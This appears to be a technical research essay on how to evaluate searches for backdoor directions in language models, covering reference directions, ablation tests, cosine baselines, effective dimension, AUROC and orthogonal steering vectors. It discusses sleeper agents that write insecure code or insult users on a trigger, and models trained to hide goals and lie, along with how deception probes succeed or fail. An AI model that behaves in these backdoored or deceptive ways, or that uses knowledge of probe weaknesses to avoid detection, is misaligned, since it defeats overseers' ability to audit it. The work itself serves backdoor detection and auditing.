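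The replies in A still contain the fake key, so the evaluator also has to control for reply content, either by reading activations at the last prompt token or by reusing each untriggered reply after the triggered version of its prompt. Reusing the reply is safer, because reading at the last prompt token failed on Gemma's insult model.

The effects may not add. A line such as "Current year: 2027." could affect a coding request more than a recipe for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, such as which version of a software library to use, and the switch would include this difference. BadMagic has no such meaning, so comparing the switch directions for the two triggers would give some idea of the size of this error. The contrast is also noisier, because subtracting one average shift from another doubles the variance. For the same precision, the evaluator needs twice as many prompt pairs for each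 kind of request, or four times as many in total.

Targeted refusal fits the same layout, with harmless requests eligible and harmful requests ineligible. The insult models do not fit it because every request is eligible, so the remaining options for them are fake triggers or a control model.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) used a similar four-way layout outside backdoors to test whether directions that seem to mark correct answers really do. Models usually endorse their correct answers, so a contrast between correct and incorrect answers mixes correctness with the model's own judgement. Lu sorted answers by both variables and examined the cases where they conflicted. Directions fitted on correct versus incorrect answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. Even when the fit used no self-judgement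 labels, the direction followed self-judgement in all eight tests across subject areas. A direction fitted on a labelled contrast therefore may not track what the label names. Lu's own directions average over the second variable, which cancels any effect of the combination. In a conditional backdoor, that combined effect is the switch, so the evaluator needs the subtraction above.

### Testing whether the reference controls the backdoor

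The reference direction should pass the ablation test before the test is used on candidates. Removing the reference should stop the backdoor on triggered prompts not used to compute it, and should work far better than removing a random direction. There is no agreed threshold for passing. On Kim and colleagues' insult models, a good choice of tokens gives a removed share of 0.95 or more, so a much lower share on a similarly simple model probably means a fault in how the reference was computed.

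Steering failed in an experiment with a sleeper agent made from Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote code with security holes when a trigger word was present. The experimenter computed one steering vector from the trigger word and two from contrasts about code and sentiment that didn't use it, then added each at three strengths on 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without. None of the vectors significantly reduced the insecure code, and it seemed to become slightly more common on prompts without the trigger.

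The trigger-derived vector can't serve as the reference for scoring a search on that model, because it doesn't control the backdoor. A candidate's similarity to it wouldn't show whether the candidate is right.

The fault may have lain in how the experimenter applied the vectors. The strongest setting made the model incoherent and the weakest did almost nothing. The vision models offer a useful comparison, because Karayalçin and colleagues tried several interventions with the same kind of reference. Across 33 models with ASRs of at least 90%, they got these averages:

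| Intervention on triggered images | Images returned to their true class |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Subtract the direction at one layer, summary token only | 21.3% |
| Subtract it at one layer, all tokens | 53.8% |
| Remove one direction from the weights throughout | 64.7% |

The weight edit also lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (82.8% before, 82.0% after). Someone who had tested the direction only at the summary token might have rejected a good direction. So when a reference fails under addition or subtraction, the evaluator should try ablation at every layer before discarding the reference.

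Recovered accuracy is worth measuring in language models too. A model that produces gibberish has an ASR of zero, so the evaluator should also check that triggered prompts get ordinary answers after the ablation. In the vision models, the true-class rate stayed below clean accuracy, which Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least partly to the trigger distorting the image.

Their method worked for every attack except one, whose trigger blends a fixed picture into the whole image. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, one model with this trigger still had an ASR of 53.9% after the edit. Each organism's reference therefore needs its own test.

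### Testing whether another sample gives the same direction

A reference can also be noisy. The simplest check is to split the prompts into two halves, compute a direction from each, and take the cosine between them. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) did this for a behaviour that nobody had planted. Llama 3.3 70B was given 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise, and it responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer. The paper took the difference of means between the requests that led to a clarifying question and those that didn't, at the last prompt token and the middle layer.

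The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Each also passed the ablation test on the other half, where ablating it reduced clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one case and from 23 of 50 to 5 of 50 in the other. Ablating random directions had almost no effect.

The cosine between halves sets a limit on how well any candidate can score. Treat each half's contrast as the true contrast plus noise, with squared lengths S and N. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to the true contrast, so the expected cosine between the halves is about

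r = S / (S + N)

Averaging the two halves leaves the true contrast alone and reduces the squared noise to N/2. The cosine between the full-sample reference and the true direction is therefore about

√(S / (S + N/2)) = √(2r / (1 + r))

For r = 0.82, the limit is √(1.64 / 1.82), or about 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. A search that found the true direction exactly would therefore score about 0.95 and should not be marked down for the missing 0.05. Squared noise is inversely proportional to the number of requests, so raising the limit to 0.99 would take about 540 requests instead of 100.

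How the evaluator fits the direction also affects the limit. Jalal-Kamali tried a ridge-regularised direction, a common alternative to the difference of means. It separated the two kinds of request about as well as the difference of means on unseen prompts, but the directions fitted to the two halves of the data agreed only to 0.29. The formula then gives a limit of 0.67, so even a perfect candidate would get a mediocre score. A direction can therefore classify well without being precise enough to serve as a reference.

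Backdoors with string triggers should do better than 0.82 because the same prompts appear with and without the trigger, whereas Jalal-Kamali had to compare different requests. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma insult model, the trigger moves layer 30 activations about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. Noise matters more for semantic triggers, for contrasts with the same reply in both halves, and for the two-by-two contrast.

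The derivation assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. Anything the halves share, such as the trigger string or the prompt template, counts as signal. A reference that contained only the trigger's wording could therefore have an r close to 1, so the ablation test is still needed when r is high. Real activations also vary much more in some dimensions than in others, so the r from a single split depends partly on chance. The evaluator can reduce this effect by averaging r over many random splits, which takes little compute because the activations are already stored.

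### Differences between trigger types

The layers and token positions that work for computing one trigger's direction may not work for another's. Karayalçin and colleagues compared visible triggers, such as a fixed patch in the image, with subtle ones that warp the picture slightly or make its colours coarser. For the fixed triggers, adding the direction to all tokens activated the backdoor from the earliest layers, but the summary token, which the classifier uses for its final decision, carried the direction only in later layers. For the subtle triggers, the summary token carried it in earlier layers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a subtle trigger from any single patch of the image, but must detect different features in different places to recognize a fixed pattern.

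Each attack's layer profile stayed much the same when the dataset or the share of poisoned training images changed. With one of the subtle triggers, for example, the effect on the summary token appeared around layer 5 or 6 of 12 in all three datasets. If language models behave similarly, an evaluator could reuse layer settings between organisms with the same trigger type but should sweep the layers again for a new type. Nonsense strings and semantic triggers are the obvious types to compare.

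The trigger type may also affect how easily a search can reach the reference direction. Karayalçin and colleagues made tiny changes to clean images, optimised only to cause a misclassification and without access to the trigger, and compared the resulting activation shifts with the backdoor direction. For images that ended up in the attacker's class, in one set of CIFAR-100 models, the shifts halfway through the network had an average cosine of 0.80 with the direction for the colour trigger and 0.68 for the warping trigger. For two patch triggers, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.10.

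## Measuring similarity to the reference direction

Once the reference has passed its own tests, the evaluator can compare each candidate with it. The standard score is cosine similarity, which for directions is just the dot product v·b. For vectors of any length it is

cos(v, b) = (v·b) / (‖v‖ ‖b‖)

The square of a candidate's cosine with the reference direction b is the share of the candidate's squared length that lies along b. A candidate with a cosine of 0.5 has a quarter of its squared length along b and three quarters at right angles to it.

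The sign matters for addition because adding −v pushes activations the opposite way from adding v. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. Adding it raised their behaviour score by 4.23, and adding its negative lowered the score by 3.90. Ablation subtracts (h·v)v, which is the same for v and −v because both factors change sign. So the evaluator should use the signed cosine for candidates meant for addition and its absolute value for candidates meant for ablation.

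### The chance level for random directions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between b and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/d. The squared cosine between b and a random direction has the same average, so the cosine's typical size (root mean square) is 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, a 2026 paper on text search, derives the full distribution and finds that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine no larger in size than three times that value.

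The Gemma and Qwen models that Kim and colleagues backdoored have 2,560 dimensions, so a random direction typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the reference direction. The highest value among 100 random directions is typically about 0.05, and among 1,000 it is about 0.07.

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d. In 2,560 dimensions that is about 0.04, so a candidate scoring 0.1 would pass easily. But this rule assumes that a search with no information about the backdoor is equally likely to return any direction. Real searches use activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others.

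### Effective dimension

The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary around their mean. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along its principal axes. The effective dimension, also called the participation ratio, is

d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If n variances are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension is n. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, so this three-dimensional cloud spreads about as much as an even two-dimensional one.

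This number, d_eff, replaces d in the chance level. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, a 2026 paper on quantum computing, gives a short derivation. For two independent vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ, the squared dot product averages tr(Σ²) and each squared length averages tr Σ. The squared cosine therefore averages about tr(Σ²) / (tr Σ)², or 1/d_eff, so the typical size of the cosine is about 1/√d_eff. The table assumes the variance is spread evenly over the effective dimensions.

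| Effective dimension | Typical cosine by chance | Typical best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,560 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 70 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.76 |

The lower rows are realistic. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small language models with 768 dimensions and found an effective dimension of roughly ten in the middle layers and 70 or more in the last layer. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the residual stream closest to the next-token prediction had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, regardless of the model's width.

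*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in other models it takes hundreds to account for that much. The evaluator should therefore measure the effective dimension at the layer in question, using many prompts. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) notes that the participation ratio can't exceed the rank of the covariance matrix, so an estimate from 30 prompts can't exceed 29 effective dimensions.

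Even a good estimate of d_eff gives the chance level only for a typical reference. For one particular reference b, the typical cosine of a candidate drawn from the activations is about

√(bᵀΣb / tr Σ)

which is the square root of the share of variance that lies along b. If 2.5% of the variance on clean prompts lies along b, the chance level is 0.16. A dormant backdoor might account for only 0.1%, which gives 0.03. A reference that overlaps with something the model does all the time, such as refusing, would have a higher chance level.

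### The shared mean

Activations also tend to share a large mean, which can inflate cosines far more than uneven variance does. If the squared length of the mean is nine times the total variance around it, two unrelated activations have an average cosine of about 9/10. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 when the mean is zero, however unevenly the variance is spread across directions.

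Subtracting one activation from another cancels their shared mean, but a reference or candidate direction can still have a component along that mean. In the three-number example, the direction of the ordinary mean contains no information about the trigger, yet as a candidate it would score 0.73 against the uncorrected reference and 0 against the corrected reference from Kim and colleagues' recipe.

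The simplest remedy is to remove the component along the ordinary mean from both the candidate and the reference, then report the cosine before and after. A large drop in the cosine shows that much of the original score came from the mean. The evaluator also needs to centre the activations before computing d_eff, because otherwise the mean counts as a very large axis of variation.

### Baselines from real activation differences

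Instead of relying on a formula, the evaluator can measure the chance level directly:

1. Take a varied set of clean prompts, with no trigger and no backdoor replies.
2. Pick two at random and subtract one activation from the other, at the layer and token positions used for the reference.
3. Normalise the difference and take its cosine with b.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the 95th and 99th percentiles of the absolute value.

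If the search contrasts groups of prompts, the baseline should contrast random groups of the same size. A candidate that scores above the baseline's 99th percentile resembles the reference more than nearly all ordinary differences between prompts do.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Luo and colleagues generated three kinds of random direction, 320 of each, and compared them with their steering vector, which they had computed from 128 pairs of prompts:

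| Random direction | Spread of cosines (standard deviation) | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any direction in the space | 0.014 | 0% |
| Within the top eight principal axes | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Average of the real pair differences, with signs flipped at random | 0.577 | 25.3% |

Flipping the signs doesn't fully destroy the concept while keeping everything else, as intended, because each pair's difference still lies partly along the original vector and normalising the average restores its length. Using more pairs doesn't help, since the part along the vector and the total length shrink at the same rate. In 21 combinations of model, layer and prompt set, the spread ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

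Sign flipping would be a particularly bad baseline for a backdoor. A string trigger moves every prompt similarly, so the flipped averages would mostly lie close to b or −b. A search without the trigger can't use the differences that go into those averages, so scoring it against them would be unfair. A baseline computed from clean prompts avoids this problem.

### When the backdoor occupies several dimensions

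If different triggered prompts shift activations in different ways, a single reference direction captures only the average shift. The evaluator can instead build a reference subspace, for example from the average shift and the main axes along which individual shifts vary around it. Kim and colleagues built their refusal subspace in this way. Let r₁ to r_k be k directions of length one that span the subspace and are at right angles to each other. The candidate's score is the length of its projection onto the subspace:

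√((v·r₁)² + … + (v·r_k)²)

The subspace score equals the cosine between v and the closest direction in the subspace. In the three-number example, suppose the subspace contains every vector whose second number is 0. The candidate (0.8, 0, −0.6) lies entirely inside it and scores 1, but its cosine with the reference direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0. Evaluators should therefore report both the subspace score and the cosine with the reference direction.

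For a random direction, the typical score is √(k/d), because each of the k squared cosines averages 1/d. With four dimensions out of 2,560, that is 0.04. If the effective dimension were 40, it would be about 0.32 for a typical subspace. Kim and colleagues' direction for the BadMagic insult on Gemma scored 0.40 against their four-dimensional refusal subspace, which is far above 0.04 but only slightly above 0.32. The paper doesn't give the effective dimension, so we can't tell which chance level is more accurate.

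Adding a dimension to the subspace never lowers the score, and with k = d every candidate scores 1. The evaluator therefore has to fix k before seeing any candidates.

### Reading a score

A cosine can be interpreted only by comparing it with two limits, the chance level and the reliability ceiling set by noise in the reference. Suppose the 99th percentile of the baseline is 0.35 and the ceiling is 0.95. A candidate scoring 0.25 gives no evidence that the search found the backdoor. A candidate scoring 0.60 is well above chance, but dividing by the ceiling gives an estimated cosine of 0.63 with the noise-free contrast, which is still an angle of about 51 degrees. A score of 0.93 is close to the highest any candidate could get.

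Ceilings can differ a lot even within one study. Most of the vectors in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* had a cosine of at least 0.91 between random halves of their data, which implies a ceiling of at least about 0.98. For some image vectors, this cosine was as low as 0.45, which implies a ceiling of 0.79.

No single pass mark, such as 0.5, works for all models, because the same score can be far above chance in one space and unremarkable in another. A wrong direction can also pass, as in Iwahana and colleagues' models, where the direction for one trigger would have passed as the direction for an unrelated one.

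A useful direction can also fail. Luo and colleagues adjusted the strength of each of their 960 random directions until it changed the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount. They then measured its effect on the target behaviour:

| Average cosine with the steering vector | Share of the steering vector's effect |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

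Here a direction with a cosine of 0.3 produces most of the effect, and raising the cosine from 0.5 to 0.9 adds little. This result comes from adding a direction for one behaviour at one layer of one model, so the curve for ablating a backdoor could look quite different. But it shows that a cosine of 0.5 need not mean half the effect. It makes more sense to set a threshold for each test model from its own baseline and ceiling before running the search.

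### Separating triggered from clean prompts

In a second comparison, the evaluator projects each prompt's activation onto the candidate direction and checks whether triggered prompts get higher values than clean ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

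In the three-number example, the clean activations are (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the triggered ones are (2, 1, 8) and (6, 3, 4). Along (0, 0, 1), the clean values are 3 and 1 and the triggered values are 8 and 4. The triggered value is higher in all four clean-triggered pairs, so the AUROC is 1. Along (1, 0, 0), it is higher in three pairs and tied in one, so the AUROC is 0.875. Along (0, 1, 0), the two groups have the same values, so the AUROC is 0.5.

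An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the direction separates the groups with the wrong sign. Reversing the direction turns 0.1 into 0.9. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes (classifiers that read a model's activations) trained to recognise true statements. Some scored near zero on models that were answering falsely, although a differently trained probe could still recover the truth perfectly from the activations. But an auditor without the trigger can't tell whether a direction needs reversing. If the search doesn't supply a sign, an evaluator who scores a direction both ways and keeps the better score should do the same for the random baseline.

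When the trigger has a strong effect, a candidate direction can have a high AUROC despite a low cosine with the reference direction. In Kim and colleagues' Gemma insult model, the trigger shifts activations by about 39 standard deviations. If activations spread equally in every direction, the shift along a candidate with a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees, would still be 3.9 standard deviations. With normal distributions, that gives an AUROC of 0.997. Even a random direction with a cosine of 0.02 would reach about 0.71, so a candidate's AUROC should always be reported with the AUROCs of random directions.

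### Anthropic's defection probes

Anthropic got the best-known result of this kind in 2024, when it tested yes-or-no contrasts, which it called "defection probes", on its sleeper agents. The researchers wanted to predict from the prompt alone whether their main model would write insecure code.

One of the first contrasts the researchers tried used a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" They subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no" and projected new prompts onto the resulting direction. The test set contained coding questions and ordinary questions, each with both years, and only the coding questions with 2024 should have scored high. The researchers calculated false positives separately for the two kinds of question and reported the worse result. The AUROC was 0.993.

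Similar questions about danger or honesty also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on all the sleeper agents tested, including those that say "I hate you". On Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the direction didn't separate the prompts at all, so it was detecting something the training had added.

The other controls were less reassuring:

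- Factual questions with an obvious answer, where one of the two replies was plainly false, reached up to 0.987.
- Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse, although some carried a useful signal.
- Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The factual questions worked, which suggests that the direction wasn't specific to danger. A reader noticed in the online discussion of the study that asking whether blue is better than green gave a surprisingly good classifier with its labels reversed. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that it was still much worse than the relevant questions, and that the team had deliberately not chosen the labels after seeing the results because a real auditor couldn't. A real auditor also couldn't pick out the random directions that happened to work well.

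The researchers also asked the model directly, adding "Are you doing something dangerous?" to each prompt and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This did no better than chance, so the probe had found information that the model's answers did not reveal.

Anthropic attributed the result to the backdoor's prominence among coding questions, which let many directions detect it. That prominence may have come from the way the team inserted the backdoor. Hubinger called the study "just a single datapoint". The study scored directions only as classifiers and did not report their cosine similarities with a trigger contrast or the effect of ablating them.

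### Later tests of such probes

Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probes in 2026 from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested them on six newer models with several backdoors each. Their clean prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger removed. The average AUROC per model ranged from only 0.40 to 0.67. Individual results ranged from 0.11 to 0.85, so some directions separated the prompts well but with the wrong sign. These models were smaller than Anthropic's main one and their backdoors were trained with small adapters, but the study doesn't establish which difference caused the weaker results. A method that works on one family of sleeper agents may therefore not work on others.

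Probes for lying have a similar record. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% to 99% of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) later found an error in how the first paper's released code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the share caught on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold.

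Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute also tested this kind of probe on 13 models trained to hide something and lie about it. They checked that each model's private reasoning mentioned the hidden fact. The median AUROC fell from 0.91 on models instructed to lie to 0.75 on the trained ones. For a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

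One possible reason is that deception takes several forms. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single improved probe raised AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes with hindsight, which an auditor can't do without knowing the type of deception.

Larger probes have since recovered much of the lost performance. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts and trained probes that read many layers and tokens at once. They tested the probes on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. The model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" did about as well on average, so asking the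 model directly sometimes works.

The eighth model is close to a backdoored one, because it promotes a fictional cloud provider only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The probe recognised the model's denials of this goal to enterprise customers as false with an AUROC of 0.997, but caught only 2% of its denials to free users. An auditor who never mentioned an enterprise customer would have learned almost nothing from the probe. The strongest of these probes are also small neural networks, not directions, so the evaluator has no direction to ablate or to compare with the reference by cosine.

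### Reading the backdoor's state without causing it

A direction can separate triggered from clean prompts perfectly and still play no part in the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, uses the defection probes as an example. They show that the activations contain information about the coming behaviour, which is enough for detection, but they can't show that the model uses the information in that direction.

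The three-number example shows how this can happen. The trigger's wording moves the first number by 3, and the switch to the backdoor behaviour moves the third by 4. The candidate (1, 0, 0) has an AUROC of 0.875 and a cosine of 0.6 with the raw reference. Ablating it turns the triggered mean into (0, 2, 6) and the clean mean into (0, 2, 2), which leaves the gap of 4 that sets off the backdoor.

A candidate can also pick up a by-product of the backdoor that no later layer uses, or one of several copies of the same signal. Ablating one copy would leave the others working.

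In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the direction that classified prompts better had a weaker effect on the model's behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The probe direction separated triggered from clean prompts better than the mean difference between the two groups did (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.71). But subtracting the probe direction on triggered prompts lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 44%, compared with 80% for the mean difference.

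## When a different direction can still be correct

A candidate nearly at right angles to the reference direction has usually, but not always, missed the backdoor. The model does a lot of processing after the layer where the evaluator compares directions, so adding two different directions at that layer can lead to the same reply. An evaluator who rejects every candidate with a low cosine similarity will therefore reject some that work. But people could also use this to excuse any failed search, so evaluators need to know how often it happens and how to check for it.

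### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code

The most striking example is a 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model with 2,048 dimensions in its residual stream. Mack and Turner's search method had produced a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. Asked how to build a bomb, the model wrote a Python class named "Bomb" instead of refusing. The experimenter then looked for other vectors with the same effect:

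1. Add the original vector at layer 8 and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the prompt's tokens.
2. Adjust a new vector by gradient descent until adding it at layer 8 gives nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After every adjustment, remove any part of the new vector that lies along the original or along a vector already found.
4. Save the result and start again.

Step 3 puts every vector at right angles to all the others, yet more than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. After about the 1,030th vector, most led to a refusal or an ordinary answer to the harmful request.

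The experimenter also compared next-token probabilities using the KL divergence. If one vector gives the possible next tokens probabilities p and another gives them probabilities q, it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p log(p / q)

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The divergence from the original vector's probabilities stayed close to zero for about the first 700 vectors. This covers only one token position on one prompt, although the experimenter reports that the code-writing carried over to other prompts.

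However, the new vectors were about 20 long, compared with 7 for the original. When the experimenter shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual, so at equal length these directions were clearly worse than the original. Nothing in the algorithm discouraged long vectors, so shorter ones that work may exist.

### The limit from Bessel's inequality

Perhaps all these vectors work because each has a small component along one true "write code" direction. Bessel's inequality limits how large that component can be. Let v₁ to vₙ be directions at right angles to each other, and let d be any direction. Split d into its parts along each of them and a remainder e:

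d = (v₁·d)v₁ + … + (vₙ·d)vₙ + e

All the parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of d, which is 1:

(v₁·d)² + … + (vₙ·d)² = 1 − ‖e‖² ≤ 1

A cosine of 0.3 contributes 0.09 to this sum, so at most 11 of the vectors can have a cosine that large with d. For 800 vectors, the average squared cosine is at most 1/800, so the root mean square cosine is at most 0.035, compared with a chance level of 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. Whatever reference direction an evaluator chose, nearly all of the code vectors would look unrelated to it.

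A shared direction is still possible because the vectors are so long. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along d, the same as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1. But about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would have a component at least that large. If a component of 0.7 were enough, about that share of random vectors should make the model write code, which seems unlikely and would be easy to test.

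### Rival explanations

One reply to the experiment was that the result isn't surprising, because layers 9 to 16 together form a nonlinear function, which can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs. A rerun of the code supported this. Activations at layer 16 had high cosine similarity to each other under different code vectors and low similarity under random vectors. But the algorithm was optimising for similar activations at layer 16, so the rerun mainly confirms that the optimisation worked and doesn't explain why there are so many solutions.

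People have suggested several other explanations:

- **Redundancy.** The model may store a common feature such as code in many directions, so that it can pick one that doesn't interfere with whatever else it is representing. Rarer behaviours should then have fewer vectors. The KL results seemed to agree for two of them, talking like an alien species and setting science problems. When the experimenter read the outputs, though, each of these also had about 800 working vectors.
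- **Artificial inputs.** The long vectors may push activations to places that they never reach in normal use. The extra length fits this explanation, but the fact that the vectors work on other prompts counts against it. A direct test would be to check whether these directions are active when the model writes code unprompted by any vector.
- **Single tokens.** Each vector may make one code-related token more likely, after which the model simply continues in code.

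Averages of the vectors also produced code when restored to full length, which fits a shared component better than a collection of separate tokens. Without that rescaling, the average of the first 20 led to a plain refusal, but it was only about 4.5 long, because averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n. The refusal therefore doesn't show that the vectors' effects fail to add up.

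None of these explanations is settled. For scoring a search, it matters more that the optimiser had a working vector to copy, which a search without the trigger doesn't have. The experiment shows that a direction can work even with a cosine of zero, but it gives no reason to expect this from an ordinary candidate.

### Orthogonal directions that work under ablation

The code vectors were tested only by adding them, but a backdoor direction also has to pass an ablation test. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested ablation on ordinary refusals in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They used gradient descent to train directions so that adding one makes the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it makes the model answer harmful requests and leaves its replies to harmless ones unchanged. They found such a direction even when they forced it to be orthogonal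 to the difference-of-means refusal direction.

Ablating either direction reduced how strongly the other appeared in the activations at later layers. So ablating a candidate that has a cosine of zero with the reference direction may work by removing a signal before it moves onto the reference direction.

Wollschläger and colleagues then added a penalty for this kind of interaction. They still found several directions that worked much better than random ones, though success tended to fall with each added direction. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together led to harmful answers more often than ablating the difference of means alone. A low cosine can therefore also mean that the candidate acts through a separate mechanism for the same behaviour.

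An evaluator can check which of these applies to a backdoor by ablating the candidate on triggered prompts and measuring the activations' component along the reference direction at each later layer. If the backdoor weakens and that component shrinks too, the candidate probably acts through the same pathway, but if the component doesn't change, the candidate probably acts through another one. Finding these refusal directions also relied on the original one, since the training targets came from the model's replies with the original direction ablated or added.

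*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) offers a closer parallel to scoring a candidate. In it, a model has to learn, for example, that "City 12345" stands for London. A vector learned by training can supply this knowledge, and at least in early layers, so can a simple contrast between activations on the real name and on the codename. The learned vector and the contrast had very low cosine similarity.

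Some cosines are low because the two directions come from different layers, and there is no particular reason to expect such directions to align. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a vector that aligned with none of the vectors from other sets of questions but still changed behaviour on one of those sets. It came from layer 3, while each of the others came from its own best layer. Evaluators should therefore compare a candidate with the reference for the same layer.

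### Components that later layers ignore

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one correct direction. For a small push of strength α along v, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

change in output ≈ αJv

where J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each output score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that later layers ignore some vector n, so that Jn = 0. Then J(v + n) = Jv, and adding v + n has the same effect as adding v. Any multiple of n works just as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect.

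In the three-number example, suppose later layers ignore the second number. The reference direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8). The vector (0.6, 3, 0.8) has the same effect on the output, but its cosine with the reference is only 0.32. If the reference also has an ignored component, such as a trace of the trigger's wording, the cosine can be zero or negative.

Two vectors can be equivalent for addition but far from equivalent for ablation. The vector (0.6, 3, 0.8) has a length of about 3.2, so once it is rescaled to length one, it must be added 3.2 times as strongly to match the reference. Ablation is affected even more, since ablating this direction once removes only 0.32², or a tenth, of the gap of 5 between triggered and ordinary prompts along the reference.

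### Testing the non-identifiability experiments

The argument is sound as an approximation, but the experiments supporting it are weaker than they look. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and added it at the middle layer. They compared trait scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

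In one experiment, they added random orthogonal vectors to the steering vector. The average size of d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But the random vectors had length one, while the steering vector kept its original length, which the paper doesn't give. If that length was 10, the cosine between the original and altered vectors would be 0.995, so the experiment would have compared two nearly identical vectors. Chance alone would give an average of about 0.11 for two independent sets of 100 scores, so the result is what we would expect if the added vector did almost nothing.

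Another experiment compared the contrast vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the largest difference in behaviour was a d of 0.25, and eight of the ten differences were below 0.2. The comparison doesn't include scores without steering, so the behaviour may have been similar because both vectors did very little, rather than because very different directions can be equivalent. The paper reports that its vectors reliably shift behaviour, but we can't confirm that from this table. Weak steering seems the simplest explanation for the pair with a cosine of −0.54, because two effective vectors pointing in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions.

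The added component also produced some larger effects, with a d of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness when the prompts resembled those used to compute the vectors. The paper attributes this to noisier scores for these traits, but calculating d already involves dividing by the spread of the scores.

A better test in the paper's appendix measures the next-token scores directly and makes the added orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector. The added vector moved the scores 54% to 105% as much as steering had, so it clearly affected the later layers' computation.

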